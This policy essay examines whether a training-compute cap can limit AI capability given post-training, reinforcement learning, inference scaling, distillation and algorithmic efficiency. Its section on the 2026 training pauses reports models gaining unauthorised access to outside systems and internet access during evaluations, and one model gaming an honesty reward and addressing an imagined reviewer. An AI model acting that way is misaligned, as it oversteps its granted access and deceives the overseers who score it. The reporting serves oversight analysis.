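The first nuclear test took place at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945 and released about as much energy as 25 kilotons of TNT. Any nuclear test has a date and a yield, so a treaty can define exactly what it forbids. The start and end of an AI model's training are harder to define. Developers keep changing the weights after pretraining, sometimes for months, and they can get better results from a finished model without changing its weights. A cap on large runs would miss any capability gained in these later steps, which often take less compute.

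### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1

DeepSeek has published more about its training than most leading developers. It pretrained V3 in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which took a little under two months on 2,048 chips. The resulting model had broad knowledge but was poor at long reasoning. It solved about 16% of the 2024 problems on the AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students.

The company then applied reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems, with a program to check each final answer. Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training it began to write out thousands of tokens of working, check it and try another approach when the first one failed. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved more than 70% of the same AIME problems. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), a paper on forecasting reinforcement learning, reports that this training took 100,000 hours on H800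 chips (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $200,000.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3, fine-tuned it on examples of readable reasoning, and put it through further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. This took about 41,000 chip-hours and produced R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

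DeepSeek kept changing the model after that. In May 2025 it published a version of R1 with more post-training on the same base. The model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%, and its average answer grew from about 12,000 tokens to 23,000. In August the company trained the V3 base on another 840 billion tokens, mainly to handle longer documents. By the usual formula, that took roughly 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

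This history clearly begins on the day pretraining started, but it has no natural end. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models treat a model's life cycle in much the same way for legal purposes. It begins with the large pretraining run and includes whatever the provider later does to the model.

One run can also lead to many models. For an experiment in maths, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a billion weights and branched off fourteen versions at different points for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*). A developer's models can therefore share part of their training instead of each coming from a separate run.

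DeepSeek's pretraining used about 27 times as much compute as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, and every later version depended on it. The premise that a run is a discrete event is fairly accurate for pretraining. But the jump in score from 16% to over 70% came from the much smaller reinforcement learning step.

### Better models from less training compute

Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Developers then learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length as R1 does. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that once needed $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training would now need only $20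 million for pretraining and the same $2 million for post-training. This estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI's releases in 2025 fit the estimate. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large pretrained model that disappointed. Epoch AI analyst Josh You says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released in August, beat GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other tasks, although it very likely used less training compute. If OpenAI's training compute had kept growing at its earlier rate, pretraining GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP.

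GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat rivals trained with less compute.

In December 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues had already estimated that most of the post-training improvements they examined, such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, helped at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates are now out of date because they were made before reasoning models and cover techniques that developers now use routinely.

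A better model does not require a larger pretraining run than the last one, but that is far from showing that a small run is enough. At around $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, even the $20 million run in Epoch AI's illustration would use about twenty times the compute allowed by MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. Its projected spending on research compute nearly doubled in 2025, to about $9 billion.

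### What reinforcement learning needs from pretraining

If reinforcement learning worked equally well on any base model, a developer under a cap could pretrain a small model and use reinforcement learning to make up the difference. Shen and colleagues tested how pretraining and reinforcement learning interact by training models to play chess, where it was feasible to vary both. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right.

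Over the range they studied, a simple formula described the results:

R = R₀ + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves at the first attempt, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. R₀ is the value of R at a reference amount of compute, C₀, and B is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C. Both R₀ and B depend on pretraining. Models that predicted human games better had a higher R₀, and models pretrained on more games generally had a higher B.

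Reinforcement learning on a weakly pretrained model achieved little. When compute was limited, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining. Shifting some to reinforcement learning helped only when there was more compute. For models with 20 million weights, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew. The maths models depended on pretraining in the same way.

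Shen and colleagues also examined how reinforcement learning changed the models' choice of moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches anything new or only makes existing skills more reliable, and in chess it did some of both.

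The experiments used at most around 10²⁰ FLOP for each stage, a ten-thousandth of MIRI's cap, so their numbers should not be applied to frontier models. The direction of the result is more useful, because it implies that a cap that limited pretraining would also reduce what developers could gain from reinforcement learning on new models, though not on strong base models that already existed.

### Longer answers, more attempts and tools

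A model in use performs about two operations per active weight for each token. An R1 answer of 12,000 tokens takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, which an H100 at its rated speed would complete in about a second. Doubling the length of the reasoning roughly doubles the compute used, none of which counts toward a cap on training compute.

Inference compute can buy a considerable improvement. DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 71% to about 87%. If a program can recognise a correct answer, one success among many attempts is enough. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

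1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in sixteen independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 1%, the chance over sixteen attempts falls to about 15%, and if it is zero, more attempts don't help.

In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning made models much more likely to succeed on the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the chance of success within sixteen attempts. More pretraining often raised that chance more. If a treaty barred a developer from large-scale reinforcement learning, the developer could therefore recover part of the benefit by running the base model many times and checking the results. This would work for computer programs with good tests, but less well for a business plan or a scientific theory, where checking the answer may be as hard as producing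 it. The developer would also have to pay for the extra attempts each time it used the model, whereas it would pay for training only once.

Tools also make a model more capable. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes Astra as able to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "with the right tools and access". For example, a model that can run code can test whether an attack works. Connecting a tool takes no training compute, although developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools well.

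The same document also has evidence that long reasoning cannot fully replace better training. OpenAI gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol twenty recent flaws in V8, the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Astra turned far more of them into working attacks than Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate its own model's danger. Extra inference can narrow the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one, but may not be able to close it for some tasks.

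### What a post-training run of 10²³ FLOP could add

Suppose a base model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pretrain, as much as all of Grok 4's training. The MIRI draft would allow a post-training run of up to 10²³ FLOP on it. That is one five-thousandth of the original compute, but still enough for a good deal of post-training.

If the model has a trillion active weights, fine-tuning it on a million examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 6% of the allowance. That would be more than enough to turn the base model into an assistant or specialise it in a field, and to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

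Reinforcement learning takes more compute, about eight operations per active weight for each token, because the model has to generate its attempts and then train on them. The allowance would cover about 1.25 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each. DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero imply around 5.3 million attempts, on a model with far fewer active weights. So the permitted run would include about a quarter as many attempts as R1-Zero's, but would start from a much stronger base model.

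How much this adds depends on how much reinforcement learning the model has already had. If the chess formula is a rough guide and each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, a base model that had received only 10²¹ FLOP of reinforcement learning would gain 20 points from another 10²³ FLOP. A model that had already received 10²⁶ FLOP would gain only 0.004 points. The formula surely does not hold exactly over such a range, and a model might improve much more on a kind of task that its earlier training left out.

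The limit would therefore do little to restrain an owner who had kept back a powerful pretrained model and barely begun to post-train it. It would restrict someone much more if they were trying to improve a finished frontier model in every area.

R1-Zero is also a useful check on the 10²³ FLOP limit. If its reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pretraining did, 3.75% of V3's compute is about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly over the limit. But chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. A direct count of the operations, assuming attempts averaged 8,000 tokens, gives only about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, far below the limit. Drafters would have to specify which count they meant, and either one leaves little room for the claim that 10²³ FLOP is too little to matter.

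### How rules count a modified model

The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total compute a developer uses to enhance a model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Reinforcement learning by the original developer therefore counts towards it. Because the threshold applies to the total, there is no need to decide where one stage ends and the next begins.

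It works less well when another company modifies the model. The Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to take on the original developer's duties, so its 2025 guidelines treat the modifying company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only the modification.

The MIRI draft, by contrast, is meant to stop dangerous improvements, not to divide up paperwork. The table applies both rules to the examples above, assuming another company made each change.

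| Modification | Share of original compute | New model under the EU guidelines? | Allowed by the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | At most about 4% | No | Depends on how FLOP are counted |
| 840 billion more tokens for V3 | About 6% | No | No |
| 10²³ FLOP on a base of 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.02% | No | Yes, with approval |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the same base | 40% | Yes | No |

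A threshold set as a fraction of the base model's training compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. R1-Zero's training transformed V3's ability in maths with about a ninth of the compute that the European rule requires. The larger the base model, the more a company can train it further before reaching the rule's one-third threshold. A fixed limit such as MIRI's avoids this problem, but developers could try to stay under it by splitting the work into several runs. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each starting from the previous run's weights, would add up to nearly 10²⁴. Inspectors would see these runs, because MIRI's draft requires approval for every run above 10²² FLOP. They would still need a rule that counts successive runs on the same weights as one.

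Synthetic data also make it harder to define how much compute went into training a model. Epoch AI asks whether the compute used to train a large model should count towards a small model that learns from its outputs. Including it could raise the total for the same small model a hundredfold.

### When reinforcement learning becomes the large run

Supporters of a cap can answer that reinforcement learning used little compute only because developers had just discovered how to use it. *Predictable GRPO* reports that the compute for this stage rose more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3, and by a similar factor between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. If the stage keeps growing, it will be as visible and as easy to cap as pretraining.

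Post-training cannot remain a low-compute alternative to scaling up pretraining for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Tripling post-training compute after that would nearly double the whole training budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected that the fast growth could not last much more than a year and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It allowed that a shortage of good data or of suitable tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

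A reinforcement learning run of 10²⁶ FLOP is big enough to count. It would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months, even at their full rated speed. Developers may also come to plan such runs as carefully as pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow predictable power laws as compute grows. The study covers reinforcement learning outside language models, but if its results carry over, a developer could use small runs to choose the settings for a large one.

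The answer is convincing for anyone who wants to overtake the best models, but weaker for someone who wants most of the benefit. In the chess formula, going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP adds as much as going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, with a thousandth of the additional compute. The size of the latest frontier runs shows how much compute developers use to get the last few increments. A cap would still allow the earlier increments, which need far less compute, unless it was set very low.

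Part of a training run can also look like ordinary use of a model. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate attempts do the same computation as chips that serve users. Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin by distinguishing the use of existing models from the training of new ones, but reinforcement learning combines the two. A large run would still use many chips, but an inspector would need to know whether the answers were used to train a model.

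### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading American developers interrupted their own training several times, which gives some practical evidence on whether training has separate parts that someone can stop. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI first stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

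OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A FLOP limit would have held back the large run and allowed the smaller ones. OpenAI judged runs by whether their environment was secure enough for the model, and a small run with access to tools could fail that test.

Anthropic paused some of its reinforcement learning environments, which are smaller units than a training run. Each environment is a set of tasks together with the software in which the model works on them and the program that scores it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic told Axios that it wanted time to introduce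 real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August most of its reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for human review.

Developers can roll back a training run and repair parts of it while it is under way, which is impossible with a nuclear explosion. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in the middle of reinforcement learning, had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint with altered environments. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth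 of them.

A second stoppage at OpenAI came in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had restarted both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, which means the pause had covered inference as well as training.

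Anthropic's delay from November to January is the only one of these interruptions that postponed pretraining. The company combined it with a restriction on use, under which it will wait 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Amodei recommends a much longer wait for the industry.

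These cases support part of the argument for a cap. The companies could identify particular reinforcement learning runs, stop them and restart them on a known date, so it is possible to regulate the later stages of training. Stopping the runs also disrupted research. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that it had no easy way round the affected work, at least for a few weeks. But a pause of eleven days is weak evidence of what alternatives a developer could find in a year.

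The companies decided what to pause using knowledge that an outside regulator would not automatically have. They knew which models they meant to deploy, which environments were risky and which runs gave a model access to tools. A FLOP limit is simpler to write down, but none of the summer pauses was based on one.

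## Distillation: taking capability from an existing model

A developer under a compute cap could also use an existing model through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. The teacher required a large training run, but the student may need only a smaller one.

### How a student learns from a teacher

The developer collects prompts, such as maths problems or programming tasks, and has the teacher answer them. A program or a person removes the wrong answers, and the developer fine-tunes the student on the rest. The student learns to predict the teacher's tokens by the same method used in pretraining. If the teacher wrote out its reasoning, the student learns to write similar reasoning.

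The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described in 2015, uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. At each token, the training program tries to reduce

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 40%, its written answer contains only one of them, but its probabilities show that both were reasonable. Companies that sell access to a model do not reveal enough to compute D, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an Interconnects article by Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3. Outsiders therefore train on written answers, and most people now call that distillation too.

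Distillation takes less compute than trial and error because the teacher can already solve the problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, writing 10,000 tokens each time, generates about a million tokens for every correct solution. A teacher that succeeds four times in five needs about 12,500. The student also gets a worked solution to copy token by token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it only a single score at the end of a long attempt. Little of the text on the internet shows careful reasoning about hard problems. People can write such examples, but Beren (2026), drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilling is vastly cheaper and gives much of the same quality.

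### The students of DeepSeek-R1

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher, fine-tuning several smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Most of these student models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the data needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one pass over that much data takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a student with 32 billion weights. The MIRI draft would not require a report for a run that small.

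The table gives results on the AIME, MATH (a broader and easier set of maths problems) and GPQA (hard science questions). Epoch AI estimates the pretraining compute of the 14-billion-parameter model. The compute figures for the other student models are based on the assumption that Alibaba used the same amount of data for each.

| Model | Active weights | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
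|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | about 8 × 10²³ | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | about 2 × 10²³ | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1, but its pretraining took about as much compute as R1's, so it is a poor example of saving compute. The 7-billion-parameter student is more relevant to a cap, because its pretraining would fit under 10²⁴ FLOP. It nearly matched R1 on MATH and solved over half of the AIME problems, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had solved about 16% before its reinforcement learning. On GPQA, which depends more on knowledge, it scored 22 points below R1.

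*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also compares distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen. The model solved 47% of the AIME problems after large-scale reinforcement learning and 72.6% after distillation. A small model can therefore gain more from a strong teacher than from its own attempts, and at much lower cost.

### Where students fall short

Competition maths is a favourable case, because answers are easy to check and R1 was very good at it. Epoch AI looked for compute savings across many kinds of task and found only patchy evidence. Olmo 3 beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one part of its developers' method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models they come from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but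 mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The saving can be far larger for a narrow skill.

Distilled models also do worse on tasks that differ from their training examples. *Probing to Refine* (2026) finds that when the problems change, the performance of smaller student models drops more than that of their teacher, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. It attributes this to the usual training method, which rewards a student for imitating fixed answers and encourages it to memorise surface patterns. Training only on final answers, without the reasoning, probably makes this worse. *Position* (2026) argues that a student trained this way can match its teacher on typical questions but fail on longer ones, or on ones that combine familiar steps in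 a new way.

This evidence doesn't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of size. The students were smaller than their teachers, and a small model may generalise badly however a developer trains it. *Probing to Refine* also promotes a new training method, which seems more valuable if the old one performs badly. A fairer comparison would use two models of the same size, as DeepSeek did with its 32-billion-parameter model, and test both on unfamiliar tasks.

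A stronger teacher does not always help either. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) measures how well a teacher's reasoning suits a given student by showing the student part of a correct solution and checking how often it can finish. Small models can struggle to follow reasoning that a much stronger model wrote. However, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) recommends the stronger teacher when the candidate teachers differ substantially, provided that distillation improves the student at all. Developers have to test which teacher works for their student, which uses some of the compute they hoped to save.

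### The accusations of 2026

American developers have accused Chinese ones of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI wrote to a US House committee on 12 February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American capabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic also said that distillation is generally legitimate and that developers routinely use it on their own models.

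The claims then grew. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to American lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In September it raised the Alibaba figure to more than 151 million between May and July, and attributed another 12 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026). The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts should not be added. Two days before the September report, American security agencies, including the FBI, had named six Chinese companies.

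None of the three companies accused in February had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". China's government has rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article mentions a report that the American company Thinking Machines used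 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, so American companies may also be training on the outputs of Chinese models.

Tian's defence does not address whether the exchanges took place. But Anthropic's counts come from its own records, and the company has a commercial interest in the dispute. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a student model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

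In Interconnects, Lambert judged that the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in the February figures would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3. That much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, though he doubts it was crucial.

Outside researchers can sometimes tell from a model's outputs that it (the "student") was distilled from another model (the "teacher"). *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports a test that identified six of seven models distilled from R1 and gave no false positives when R1 was removed from the list of possible teachers. In a broader experiment, the test was 83% accurate for unfamiliar students but only 61% accurate for unfamiliar teachers. It therefore works best when researchers can first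 study other known students of the same teacher. R1 has many known students, but Claude's are harder to find because Anthropic does not allow competitors to distil it.

### Why open models are only months behind

Many of the strongest models with public weights come from the accused companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better than the best open model. The test was lenient because it counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled results. Requiring the open model to have a higher score would lengthen the lag to six months.

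The true gap between open and closed models is probably wider than public benchmarks suggest, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

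Distillation probably helps open developers stay this close, but they also copy published methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several other developers had their own within months. Open developers also create new methods, including some that American companies use. Some open models come from OpenAI and Google, which can freely distil their own strong closed models.

The timing also makes distillation less likely to be the main cause. Epoch AI uses three months as an example of how long a new training run takes. With a lag of four months, a developer that waited for a rival's release would have one month left for everything else, unless it only fine-tuned a model it already had. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert thinks Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out too soon after Anthropic's Fable 5 to have gained much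 from distilling it.

Kimi K2.5 shows how hard it is to separate the effect of distillation from other causes. Moonshot released the model in January 2026, having trained it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the same as Grok 4, which had used some 86 times as much compute half a year earlier. Part of that difference may come from distillation, part from better algorithms and part from Grok 4 being inefficient for its size, but nobody outside Moonshot can say how much is due to each.

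### Whether a student can pass its teacher

A student model can surpass its teacher, so a cap may not hold back someone using distillation to build something more capable than today's best model. The teacher can attempt a hard problem many times, and a program can keep only the correct solutions. A student trained on these solutions may learn to solve the problem at the first attempt. This works much like reinforcement learning on a developer's own model, and has the same limits.

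A developer can also combine several teachers. One may be best at maths and another at programming, and a student that learns from both could be better overall than either. Lambert reports that developers increasingly use several teachers in post-training.

Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of Opus, its larger model. Lambert believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from unreleased versions of Opus. Frontier developers also keep some models internal to generate training data. This is the best argument that distillation can extend the frontier, since a company could use each model to produce better data for the next. But Anthropic has not confirmed Lambert's explanation, and it also trained Sonnet in other ways.

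The rest of the evidence suggests distillation mainly spreads existing capability. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Beren says developers mostly use distilled data to get a model started, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. In that stage, the model has to generate its own attempts. Generating them is most of the cost, and a teacher's answers cannot replace them. Lambert therefore thinks distillation matters less than it did before developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

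### Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

Nuclear states have copied from one another too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the Fat Man plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to build a reactor and produce their own plutonium. They also tested the bomb, even though the Americans had already shown that the design worked. In 1951 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own design that was lighter and about twice as powerful.

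A National Academy of Sciences committee considered the same kind of help in 2002, ranging from tips about dead ends to computer programs, working drawings and complete weapons. The committee thought such help could make it much easier for a state to build compact implosion weapons and reduce the number of tests it needed. One full test would confirm that the blueprint was genuine and that the state had copied it correctly, though the explosion might be too large to hide.

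Distillation resembles Soviet atomic espionage in that the recipient skips most of the work of discovery but still has to make the product. A student model needs its own pretraining, just as the Soviet Union needed its own plutonium. But Fuchs explained how the bomb was built, whereas a teacher model's answers show what it can do and reveal little about how its developer trained it. The Soviet Union could use what it learned from Fuchs to design a better bomb, while a developer that has only copied answers still has to find out how to improve on them.

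Someone who obtains a copy of the weights has received something closer to a complete weapon, and has no need to distil at all.

### Who could distil under a cap

The MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models, so strong teachers would remain available. Their owners could distil them most effectively, since they can use the full output probabilities and any unreleased models. But they would gain the least, because they already have the teacher and would mostly get cheaper versions of it.

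Developers behind the frontier would gain more from distillation than those at it. They could buy access to a closed model or download an open one. If companies refused to sell access to their best models, Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that Chinese developers would suffer only a temporary setback, with the small independent ones hit hardest. Nobody can withdraw an open model once others have downloaded it. A developer can also keep the answers it has already collected from a closed model, since four billion tokens of text take up less than 20 gigabytes.

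A cap on training compute would limit very large-scale distillation. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba contained 10,000 tokens, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on all of them would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, three times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training. Copying a narrow skill takes much less compute. This is a serious gap in the cap, because a model that is very good at, say, breaking into computer systems can be dangerous without broad knowledge.

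For broad capability, the earlier formula for the delay gives a rough idea of how much distillation would help. If distillation divides the compute a student needs by d, the delay becomes

t = ln(C / (d × L)) / ln(r)

If d is 5 and algorithms improve threefold a year (r = 3), the delay for a capability at the level of Grok 4 falls from about 5.7 years to 4.2. At the highest estimate of r, 60, distillation saves less than five months. The true savings may be smaller, because estimates of r may already include some of the benefit of distillation.

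The formula applies only to capabilities that some teacher already has. For anything beyond the best existing model there is little to copy, so d is close to 1 and distillation hardly shortens the delay. Once nobody trains stronger teachers, the existing ones remain useful until legally trained students catch up. On these figures, students would gain little from a teacher at Grok 4's level after about four years.

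## Algorithmic efficiency: the same capability from a smaller run

Distillation works only if somebody has already trained a stronger teacher. A developer without one can still use better network designs, training settings or data to reach a given capability with less training compute. This kind of improvement, called a gain in algorithmic efficiency, has been rapid for more than a decade. If it continues under a cap, developers will eventually be able to use a legal run to reach a capability that requires an illegal one today.

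### Measuring the yearly gain

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute models from different years need to reach the same score. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, as its baseline. By 2019 a developer could match AlexNet's score with one forty-fourth of the FLOP, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

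Estimates of how much algorithms contribute to progress depend on the score researchers choose as the target. As Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains, old models can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. The same models might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard score, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

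The usual figure for language models is about threefold a year and comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Its method starts from a scaling law and treats later models as if they had more weights, N, and more training data, D:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of the model, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates that best fit the data. The fitted rates imply that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still relies on a 2024 study for its estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows two- to sixfold a year.

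Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability. To separate better methods from bigger runs, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, models of different sizes share the same training recipe, so the differences between them show what compute alone achieves. Their equation is

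K = k × ln(F) + b

The effect of compute on capability, k, averaged 0.168, and the quality of the methods, b, rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The training FLOP needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Tracking the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9.

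A rough forecast from the same numbers is that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if a cap froze training runs at their present size and research went on as before. That is a little over half the recent trend of 0.55 units a year.

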